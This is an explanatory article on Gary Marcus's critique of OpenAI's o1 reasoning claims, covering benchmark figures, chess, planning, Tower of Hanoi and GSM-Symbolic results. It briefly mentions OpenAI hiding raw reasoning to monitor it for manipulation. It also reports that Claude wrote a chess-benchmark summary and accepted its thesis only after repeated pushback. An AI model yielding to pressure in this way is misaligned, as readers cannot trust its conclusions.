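# Gary Marcus on OpenAI's o1 and its claims to reasoning

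## What OpenAI released and what Marcus said in September 2024

OpenAI o1 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It was the first that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released an early version on 12 September 2024 and said that it could reason. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied the same day. He acknowledged that o1 was impressive but denied that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as versatile as a person. He also doubted that letting it think for longer would achieve what OpenAI suggested.

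Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. In *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, a Substack essay of 11 October 2024, he traced his objection to his work of 1998 and 2001, which argued that standard neural networks do not extrapolate reliably. He holds that they generalise well only within distribution, meaning on cases similar to their training examples. He has described training an early network to solve a very basic equation using only even numbers. It worked on even numbers that were not in its training data but failed on odd ones. He proposes adding symbol manipulation, which is used in algebra and ordinary computer programs and lets a rule about *x* hold for any number *x* stands for. Systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation are called neurosymbolic AI.

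### How o1 differed from GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the OpenAI model that o1 had to improve on. Users already knew that telling such models to go step by step helped with hard questions. GZERO Media (2024) explained that a system that guesses the next word does badly when it has to produce a complex answer all at once, and that breaking the task into simple steps leaves less room for error. The intermediate steps are called a chain of thought.

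OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training strengthens the behaviour behind the high scores. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the research post that accompanied the release, reported that o1 had learned in this way to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and switch approach when the current one was failing. The post leaves out how OpenAI scored the attempts and which problems it used for training. These omissions matter because much of Marcus's argument depends on where the training data came from.

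The other change was thinking time, the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam, one against training computation and one against thinking time, and accuracy climbed steadily in both. But the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each further gain took several times as much computation as the last. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the data available for the first stage of training had been the bottleneck for earlier models, and that "we can now scale inference" (the running of a finished model), according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's o1 model is a new paradigm* (2024).

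OpenAI hid the model's reasoning steps from users and showed them a summary written by the model instead. It gave several reasons. It wanted to monitor the raw steps for signs of problems such as manipulation, which would only work if the model could write freely, and it did not want to show the public unfiltered steps. It also listed "competitive advantage". Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that the hidden steps still counted towards the output of a request even though developers could not inspect them.

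### The launch figures

OpenAI used the o1 name for several models. In September 2024 it released two of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, the latter a smaller and cheaper model meant mainly for coding. It did not release the full o1, which produced the most striking results, until 5 December 2024. In an appendix, OpenAI gave figures for o1-preview and the full o1 on three main tests. AIME is a fifteen-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates the entrants. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

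| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 (then unreleased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating (percentile) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| – physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| – chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
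| – biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

(OpenAI's figures do not quite agree with each other: the body of the same post puts GPT-4o's single-attempt AIME score at 12%.)

These are large improvements, and o1-preview achieved a good part of them. But the most widely repeated figure, 83%, was the unreleased model's score when its answers were chosen by a vote over 64 attempts. In its product announcement, OpenAI (2024) compared that figure with GPT-4o's 13% without mentioning the vote, and Gizmodo then attributed it to o1-preview. The o1-preview model available in ChatGPT that week solved fewer than half of the AIME problems on a single try.

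More computation could raise the scores further. When o1 produced 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem and a second trained component picked the best, its score rose to 93%. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same conditions as the human contestants. With the permitted 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points and landed in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The model's attempts therefore included good solutions, but at 10,000 submissions the contest's own grader was finding them.

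OpenAI also acknowledged that the gains were uneven. Human raters who compared anonymous answers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some tasks involving ordinary language. In the product announcement, the company conceded that "for many common cases GPT-4o will be more capable in the near term", partly because o1-preview could not yet browse the web or accept files and images. The lack of file uploads has nothing to do with reasoning, but the raters' preferences are harder to dismiss as unrelated to it.

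The gains within GPQA were similarly uneven. From GPT-4o to o1, the single-attempt score rose by 33 points in physics and by fewer than 8 in biology. Perhaps the biology questions depend more on knowing facts than on reasoning, in which case thinking longer would probably not help much.

### The hot take and the Substack post

Marcus first responded with what he called a "hot take" on X, posted in the middle of a busy day. He then wrote a short Substack post around it, which includes the X text as an image.

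The Decoder's *Users share initial reactions to OpenAI's new "o1" AI model*, published the day after the release, preserves part of what Marcus wrote on X. According to The Decoder, Marcus called the model impressive but not a breakthrough in general AI, and complained that OpenAI had given too little detail about how it worked and had disclosed its benchmark results incompletely. The first complaint was fair, given what the research post omits. The second is harder to judge, because OpenAI published separate figures for o1-preview and the full o1, but outsiders could not run the full model to check its scores.

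In a passage that The Decoder quotes at length, Marcus disputed the inference that because o1 does remarkable things in seconds, it will do amazing things if it runs for a month. He called this "HIGHLY speculative" and wrote that it "probably won't work nearly as well as OpenAI wants you to think". He added that he had not yet seen any data showing a massive difference between running for a week and running for a minute. The Decoder paraphrased this as a complaint that no solid evidence linked longer thinking to better results. That claim is stronger than the one Marcus made, and it is wrong, since OpenAI's chart showed such a link on AIME. The chart could not show how far the curve would keep rising, or whether it would rise at all for work that looks nothing like an exam.

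In the Substack post, Marcus described the X text as his "usual cautions" that language models are not really AGI, then added a point he wished he had included there. He wrote that the new system appeared to "depend heavily on synthetic data", meaning training examples produced by computers instead of people, and that such data may be easier to produce in some domains than in others. He gave "some aspects of math" as an example of a domain where the data is easy to produce and where o1 did best.

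He did not explain the mechanism, but it is not hard to reconstruct. Training a model on chains of thought requires an enormous number of worked solutions, and people rarely write out their working in full. A model can generate the solutions instead, provided that something can sort the good from the bad. In arithmetic or programming, a program can do this by comparing the final answer with the right one or by running the code. No program can mark an essay on the causes of a war, or advice to a friend, in the same way. If this is how o1 improved, its gains should be largest in fields with checkable answers.

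Marcus was guessing about the data, as his wording ("appears to", "may be") shows. ARC Prize, which runs a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles on which o1 scored only modestly, made a similar guess. It concluded that o1 makes far fewer mistakes when its synthetic training data covers the sequence of steps a task needs.

The rest of the Substack post is about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Marcus recalled that in November 2023 Altman had surprised him by echoing his view that current techniques alone would not lead to AGI. Marcus thought Altman had done so again by describing o1 as "still flawed, still limited" and more impressive on first use than later. "Even Sam is starting to see it," Marcus wrote. He found Altman's description almost identical to what he had predicted about GPT-4 on Christmas Day 2022.

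Marcus read rather a lot into the remark. At the end of the sentence, which Gizmodo printed in full, Altman said that o1 seems more impressive at first "than it does after you spend more time with it". He was being candid about his own product, but he also called the new models the "beginning of a new paradigm: AI that can do general-purpose complex reasoning". Altman evidently thought that the first version was flawed and that the approach was right. Marcus disputed the second point and left it out of his post.

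### Eating crow, and declaring AGI

Tyler Cowen, an economist who blogs at Marginal Revolution, collected enthusiastic first-day reactions to o1 in a post titled *Strawberry Alarm Clock!* (Strawberry had been OpenAI's code name for the model). He linked to Marcus's reaction as the closest Marcus would ever come to "eating crow". The joke is good but not very accurate, since Marcus had conceded that the model was impressive without withdrawing anything he had said.

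The people Cowen quoted went much further than OpenAI had. Deep Prasad said the new model was as intelligent as most PhDs in mathematics, physics and the life sciences. OpenAI reported in its research post that o1 beat experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, but warned against that conclusion, saying the result meant only that the model was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve. Ethan Mollick, a professor of management who had tried o1 before its release, listed a gold medal at the Math Olympiad among the day's milestones. OpenAI had claimed no such medal, and the closest result in its post was the informatics one with 10,000 submissions per problem. Cowen also reported that a user called Taelin claimed AGI had arrived.

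Cowen's own argument was more interesting than these. He pointed out that the model "can think for longer yet" and said that anyone writing lukewarm commentary had probably failed to grasp what that meant. Shital Shah, whom he also quoted, thought that money and training text no longer limited progress and that "time is the only limit" now. This is the inference that Marcus called highly speculative. On the day of the release, neither side had evidence about runs of a week or a month.

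The AGI claim resurfaced in December, this time from an OpenAI employee, Vahid Kazemi, who wrote on X that in his opinion "we have already achieved AGI and it's even more clear with O1". By AGI he meant "better than most humans at most tasks", not better than any human at any task. To the objection that language models merely follow recipes, he replied that the scientific method is itself a recipe and that examples can teach anything. The NESS's *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) granted that the claim was somewhat reasonable under Kazemi's definition but rejected it, arguing that language models are still brittle and easy to throw off when a user pushes them past what they handle well.

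Marcus also emphasizes brittleness. But he didn't define AGI in the September post, so whether he was right that o1 was not AGI depends on which definition one uses. Business Insider noted that OpenAI had that summer placed its own technology at stage two on a five-stage scale of intelligence, so the company in effect agreed with Marcus, as did most of the press.

### The claims that later models can test

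Marcus's more specific claims are easier to check, though they come from several texts. His short September Substack post lists no failures. He described some, including tic-tac-toe, in his other posts on X that week. In his October essay, he cited o1's trouble with larger planning problems and longer multiplications, and gave illegal chess moves as a continuing failure of formal reasoning.

These examples illustrate the claim that o1 fails at simple tasks with explicit rules, which a conventional program would always get right. Others were finding such failures too. The Decoder reported that o1-preview could now count the Rs in "strawberry", which GPT-4o had famously failed to do. But when the writer Ed Zitron asked it for every US state whose name contains an A, it took 18 seconds to answer and included Mississippi. One such error proves little, and Marcus knew that defenders of language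 models would dismiss any single mistake. In October he replied that the failures were "too broad and systematic" to dismiss. Evidence against him would therefore be a model that gets the whole class of tasks right, at sizes well beyond its training examples, rather than one that has merely stopped making a famous mistake.

Marcus's claim that o1's gains are narrow rests on his tentative September remark about synthetic data. If the claim is right, o1 should improve more in fields with checkable answers than in fields without them. Even spectacular progress in mathematics would not refute it, because he expected the method to work there.

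His doubt about longer thinking is the most open to disproof of the three, and also the vaguest. He set no threshold for "not nearly as well as OpenAI wants you to think," and OpenAI promised nothing about month-long runs in either of its launch posts. Evidence can settle his remark about a week against a minute by showing whether much longer runs solve problems that short ones cannot.

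## Tic-tac-toe, chess and problems that grow longer

### Tic-tac-toe

Marcus brought up tic-tac-toe in a reply to Noam Brown, who had written on X that OpenAI wanted future versions of o1 to think for hours, days or even weeks. Marcus doubted that this would lead to scientific breakthroughs, noting that, by Brown's own admission, o1 was "still unreliable even at tic-tac-toe". Tangermann's *OpenAI’s New “Strawberry” AI Is Still Making Idiotic Mistakes* reports that Brown did admit this, so the two men's disagreement was about what the failure implied.

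Neither gave an error rate. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* includes one user's account of the unreliability. The user repeatedly beat o1 at tic-tac-toe in a single chat with the same strategy, a fork, which creates two threats when the opponent can block only one. When told to vary its play, o1 made seemingly random moves, including mirror images of moves it had already tried. In the last game, the user deliberately left o1 a winning move and set up another fork, and o1 conceded. Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw if both sides play correctly, so o1 played poorly, though this is only one person's chat.

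The best-known later trial involved GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, proposed a game of "rotated tic-tac-toe", with the grid turned 90 degrees before play. Futurism reported that GPT-5 correctly explained that every winning line becomes another winning line. It then claimed that human players might find the rotated board harder, which is nonsense because a three-by-three grid looks the same after the turn, and it produced garbled drawings to illustrate the point. The exchange is poor evidence about whether GPT-5 can play, because its mistake was about people rather than the rules, and Smith never played a game against it.

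Evidence from 2026 is thin. GameTheAI's *February 2026 Leaderboard* (2026) rates models by having them play each other. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash led at tic-tac-toe with ratings of 1,404 and 1,403, and GLM-4.7 came fifth with 1,199. On the usual Elo scale, a rating gap of about 200 means the stronger player should take roughly three-quarters of the points. Perfect players would draw every game, so some of these models were evidently still losing, either on the board or through badly formatted moves. The ratings can't show whether the two leaders ever lose to correct play.

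### Illegal chess moves

In his October essay, Marcus described the data on illegal chess moves as anecdotal. The early finding about o1-preview was not his. Mathieu Acher, a researcher at INSA Rennes in France, noticed in the week of the release that it kept suggesting illegal moves in response to certain puzzles. (The miscounted letters and the muddled river-crossing riddle that circulated that week also came from other users.)

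Acher repeated the exercise a year later, in August 2025. *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* reports that a simple four-move sequence led both versions of GPT-5 to make an illegal move, though Acher acknowledged that this was a very specific example. A sequence chosen to cause trouble shows that the weakness exists, but not how often it matters in ordinary play. At an exhibition tournament between leading models that month, most games ended in checkmate rather than in disqualification for illegal moves, although The Spectator called the standard of play "woeful".

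In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had each model play 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Models without reasoning training lost 72% of their games by failing to produce a valid move or command. Reasoning models lost 24% this way, and OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, won all 30 games at its medium setting. However, the models could ask for a list of legal moves at every turn, which removes much of the difficulty Marcus had in mind. Against a chess engine, o3 at its low setting earned a rating of 758, only slightly above the average for human players online.

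The ChessBench benchmark gives a better idea of how often newer models break the rules. Its coherence score multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal move. According to *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of its results from July 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.810, Claude Fable 5 0.764 and o3 0.716. Neither share can exceed 1, so GPT-5.4 made an illegal move in at most 8.5% of its games and Claude Fable 5 in at most 23.6%. The example Marcus gave in 2024 has held up rather well, since a conventional chess program would score exactly 1 and no listed model did.

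The summary goes further, concluding that language models lack an adequate internal model of the board. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But a model that only has to copy a move from a list should be right every time. More than a quarter of its moves were still illegal, so something besides working out the rules was going wrong, perhaps the format of its answers. And 8% is so far below what the coherence scores imply for the leading models that it must come from a weaker model or a harder set-up. Claude, itself a language model, wrote the summary and accepted its thesis only after repeated pushback, according to jonathan (2026) in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*. The coherence scores come from ChessBench's own pages and don't depend on the summary's interpretation.

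*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), which varied how familiar the positions were, better supports Marcus's explanation. The models made illegal moves more often as positions became less like anything they were likely to have seen, and in the least familiar positions every GPT model tested did so at least 70% of the time. Marcus would predict this of systems that generalise well only within distribution. But the researchers tested GPT-5 with more reasoning effort separately, so the 70% figure probably describes models that were reasoning very little.

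### Plans that grow longer

For planning, Marcus relied on a test by Subbarao Kambhampati's team at Arizona State University, and summarised the result as "ok on small problems, but quickly tails off". In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview within a week of its release on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. They also disguised the problems by renaming the objects and actions without changing the logic. The model had to write out the plan without help from a planning program.

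| Problems | Number | Best earlier language model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 blocks, plans of 2–16 steps | 600 | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same, with disguised names | 600 | under 5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with random strings as names | 600 | 0% | 37.3% |
| 6–20 blocks, plans of 20–40 steps, ordinary names | 110 | not reported | 23.6% |

Most of the larger problems that the model solved needed fewer than 28 steps. The team also altered 100 small problems to make them unsolvable. The model correctly labelled only 27 of these as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in the three sets of 600, taking about a quarter of a second per problem.

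Marcus's summary is accurate about length, but it leaves out the disguised problems, where o1-preview did far better than any earlier model. Kambhampati's team took that improvement seriously and called o1 an "approximate reasoner", whereas they described earlier language models as approximate retrievers. They repeated the description in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) but stressed that o1 was still fallible. They also suspected that o1-preview had a cap on its thinking, which may have lowered its scores. Marcus used the team's data to argue that language models don't reason formally, but the team thought o1 did something like reasoning, though unreliably.

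o1-preview's success also depended on the kind of problem, not only its length. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on ten problems in each of six domains. It solved all ten in two domains, including Blocksworld, nine in another, and none in the remaining three. In Barman, one of those three, a robot mixes cocktails under rules such as keeping one hand free while filling a glass, and every plan the model produced broke a rule. Ten problems per domain is a small sample, but the difference between zero and ten is hard to attribute to luck.

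Newer models do much better on the same kind of task. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools, not even the ability to run code, and checked every plan with a separate program. For comparison, they ran conventional planners for up to 30 minutes per problem.

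| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (not a reasoning model) | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat a prize-winning planner overall, and on Blocksworld it solved 34 of 45 problems to the planner's 29. It was much weaker on some other domains, such as Rovers, where it solved 16 to the planner's 31. It also used far more computing power.

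The disguised problems test Marcus's view more directly, and Gemini solved only 6% fewer problems when they were disguised. This may be partly because it recognized the underlying puzzle in four of the domains and named it in its chain of thought. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems than before. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer problems, so changing the names still makes some models considerably less successful.

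Researchers have also rerun parts of PlanBench, the collection of problems that Kambhampati's team used. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash, without help from a planner, averaged about 97% on four sets of problems, one of them a disguised version of Blocksworld. GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, with large differences between sets. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with the researchers' planning system.

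### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, appeared to show the same failure more clearly. It tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size could be adjusted. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A short program can solve the puzzle at any size, but the models had to list every move themselves and could not run code.

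Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that their accuracy fell to around zero. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, its chains of thought became shorter, even though it had plenty of room for longer ones.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called it "truly embarrassing" that language models could not reliably solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957. He conceded a weakness in his argument: many people also fail the puzzle with eight disks. He answered that we invented calculators because people are unreliable at long, tedious tasks, and that AGI should combine human adaptiveness with a computer's reliability. That is a sensible goal for AGI, but it gives up the stronger claim that failing the puzzle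 shows a system doesn't reason, since people who fail it can reason.

The main rebuttal, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), described a small experiment in which critics asked models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others did this with very high accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so allowing code would reveal nothing about reasoning. Their objection is reasonable, since the program is a textbook exercise. Still, the result narrows down the failure, because these models could state a correct general procedure but could not carry it out by hand hundreds of times.

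The critics also argued that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows almost mechanically from the last, while a much shorter puzzle can require more search. This might explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected instead that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which is also Marcus's explanation, but the experiment doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

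Running out of space, another complaint, does not explain the models' failures at the sizes that matter, because with eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. In a revised version of the paper, the Apple team did drop the largest Hanoi puzzles and the river crossings for six or more pairs, which need a bigger boat than the original experiment provided.

Marcus answered seven such objections in a post. One was that everyone already knew these models generalise poorly, and he asked why anyone then saw them as the "royal road to AGI". In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison was unmoved because he cares only whether the models are useful. He added that they become more interesting when combined with tools.

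A sliding-tile puzzle from early 2025 shows the effect of tools. When asked directly for the shortest solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and reappeared. When first asked how to approach such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran code that found the correct 15-move solution. Marcus thinks that in cases like this, outside symbolic code makes up for the model's weaknesses.

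### Why accuracy falls with length

Marcus's October essay discussed multiplication alongside planning. He wrote that accuracy falls as the numbers get larger and that "even o1 suffers from this", whereas a calculator would get everything right. He showed the o1 results as an image and did not discuss the figures.

A fall of this kind doesn't require any inability to reason, and a careful person working with a pencil would show the same sort of decline. If a task consists of *n* independent steps, each done correctly with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer, then the answer is right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a model gets through 10 steps about 90% of the time, but through 100 steps only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it gets through 100 steps about 90% of the time. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products,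 even before the additions. A model would get all 400 right about 67% of the time at 99.9% per step, and less than 2% of the time at 99%.

A drop in accuracy on longer problems does not prove that a system isn't reasoning. A system that reasons but sometimes makes mistakes could produce the same curve as one that never reasons.

But independent slips don't fully explain the results either. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the small Blocksworld problems. Even if every plan took only two steps, the assumption most generous to this explanation, each step would succeed about 98.9% of the time, and a 40-step plan should come out right 64% of the time. The actual rate for plans of 20 to 40 steps was 23.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi a little under 80% of the time, by Marcus's reading of the chart. Eight disks need about twice as many moves, so accuracy should have dropped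 to about 64%, but it dropped to almost nothing. The model also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which a constant error rate wouldn't predict.

Marcus's "too broad and systematic" reply has some force here, since stray errors would not explain such a steep collapse as the problems grew. More blocks mean more to keep track of and more to search through at each step, and a cap on thinking would hurt long problems most. None of that implies that the model was only matching patterns, and a pure pattern matcher would have had trouble solving 224 problems in which every name was a random string.

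In planning, the point of collapse has moved a long way as models have improved. o1-preview mostly failed beyond 28 steps. Corrêa and colleagues later found valid plans of more than 200 steps from several models, including one from GPT-5 that ran to 1,729 steps. To have even odds of finishing a plan that long, a model can make no more than about one error in 2,500 steps. A single success doesn't establish that rate, and the plan came from an elevator-scheduling domain where the actions repeat a lot.

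### Mistakes that the next model corrects

In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objected to Marcus's use of the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. Marcus had recently asked it a series of questions and offered its mistakes as evidence against the hype about AGI. Todd put the questions to o1 instead. GPT-4o had left several states out of a table of US states, but o1 listed all 50 and added population densities without apparent trouble. Todd also changed a question about counting the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces to one about US states, and o1 seemed to manage that too. He did not check every entry and expected that some were wrong.

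Todd saw a pattern going back to 2020, when Marcus published problems that GPT-2 couldn't solve. GPT-3 solved most of them. Marcus then listed 15 that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those.

Marcus could fairly reply that he never claimed any particular question would stay unsolved. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* takes an extreme version of this position, arguing that even if later models solved every task it lists, this would be no evidence that they were closer to AGI, because developers can train on any known example. That worry is reasonable, but taken this far it means that only failures count as evidence. New, larger problems avoid this difficulty because nobody can have trained on the exact questions. Corrêa and colleagues used such problems in their planning tests, whereas Todd reran published questions.

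## Altered benchmark questions and unfamiliar puzzles

Benchmark questions circulate online, so a model can accidentally be trained on them. It may then do well on the published questions and badly on slightly different ones. If o1's gains over GPT-4o came from training on those questions, they should shrink when the questions change.

### New names, new numbers and five small kiwis

Marcus built his October essay around *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple. They started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times.

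They also made harder versions by adding clauses that change the calculation. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. If the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24. A 25% discount on bills over $10 then reduces that to $18.

The last version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

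| Questions | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, full test set | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| The 100 originals behind the templates | 95.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| New names and numbers | 94.9% | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| The same, one real clause added | 93.9% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| The same, two real clauses added | 88.0% | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| GSM-NoOp (irrelevant clause added) | 63.1% | 66.0% | 77.4% |

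Adding an irrelevant clause to the questions lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1% and left o1-preview 17.5 points below its score on the full GSM8K. Marcus called the GSM-NoOp result "particularly damning" and concluded that nobody could build reliable agents on this foundation. He added that Robin Jia and Percy Liang had found a similar weakness in 2017.

But the table doesn't fit well with the idea that o1's gains were specific to the benchmark. On GSM8K itself, o1-preview didn't outscore GPT-4o. It led only on the harder or more misleading versions, by six points when two clauses were added and by 14 when an irrelevant one was added. Marcus was right that o1-preview was still easy to distract, but he didn't mention that it was considerably harder to distract than GPT-4o.

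Marcus also quoted one of the Apple researchers as saying that changing names can alter results by about 10%. That figure fits the weaker models better than the stronger ones. When both names and numbers were changed, GPT-4o's score fell by an average of 0.1 points and o1-preview's by 3.3. The comparison is based on only 100 original questions, so a score of 96% is compatible with a true rate between about 90% and 98%.

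Even for small models, the evidence that new names and numbers lower scores is weaker than it first looked. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov found that one template draws its total number of toys from between 100 and 500, while the original question has 62. By their estimate, the larger numbers in that template would lower the score of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone, and its overall drop was only 5.9 points. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in eight. Larger numbers accounted for about half of those. But the retest did not include the o1 models or GSM-NoOp, the part of the original study that counts against o1.

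### How irrelevant was the irrelevant clause?

Mirzadeh and colleagues printed two different mistakes that o1-preview made. The first was on a question that gives the current prices of school supplies Liam is buying and adds that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The correct answer is $291, because the question asks what he pays now, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

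In the second, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3. The question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $60. o1-preview misread the question, left out the donated food and answered $39. The word "if" makes this mistake easy, and some people would probably make it too.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that clauses of the second kind explain nearly the whole effect. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers rebuilt them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a distracting clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, which gave them 945 usable ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and they kept only the 117 that passed. For example, they kept a discount for buying 50 or more anchors in a question about a smaller purchase, but rejected a note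 that a basketball player's three-pointers had later turned out to be two-pointers, which changes the score.

On the unfiltered questions, the drop was almost the same as in Apple's study. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o result matters most because the researchers used the August 2024 version, so better training since then can't explain why the effect vanished.

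The filter is the weak point. GPT-5.5 rejected seven of every eight clauses, and some of those look fine. One said that the goods had been on sale for €12 each the month before. A careful reader would ignore that clause, and it closely resembles the inflation clause that misled o1-preview. A clause that confuses GPT-5.5 probably confuses other models too, so the filter may have removed the questions most likely to mislead them. The test's 117 questions are also too few to rule out a drop of several points.

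The researchers also had Claude Opus audit the clauses. Its audit often differed from GPT-5.5's, and it would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. The losses were indistinguishable from zero on this larger selection too, so the finding does not depend on GPT-5.5's stricter selection.

The charitable reading is that a model subtracts the small kiwis because details in a question are usually there for a reason. If so, a few worked examples should correct the error. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple put eight examples in the prompt whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause. Llama3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse, which counts against the charitable reading. But these are small models, and a stronger one might have improved.

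Nobody has rerun the test on o1. Its 17.5-point drop probably includes both plain errors, like Liam's bill, and defensible readings of the questions, in unknown proportions. Marcus's general conclusion about language models depended on the whole drop being a failure of reasoning, but most of GPT-4o's drop apparently wasn't.

### ARC-AGI in 2024

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that familiarity would help as little as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The day after o1-preview came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave these scores:

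| Model | Minutes per puzzle | Semi-private puzzles | Public puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 5% | 9% |
| o1-mini | 3.0 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| o1-preview | 4.2 | 18% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.5% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 14% | 21% |

o1-preview's results on the ARC Prize puzzles are the best early evidence for Marcus's side. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, matched o1-preview on the public puzzles in less than a tenth of the time. Ryan Greenblatt had already reached 43% by having GPT-4o write about 2,000 candidate programs per puzzle and checking each against the examples. ARC Prize explained that o1 had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, so it would struggle where it could not reuse a familiar pattern of steps. That explanation is very close to what Marcus means by generalizing within distribution.

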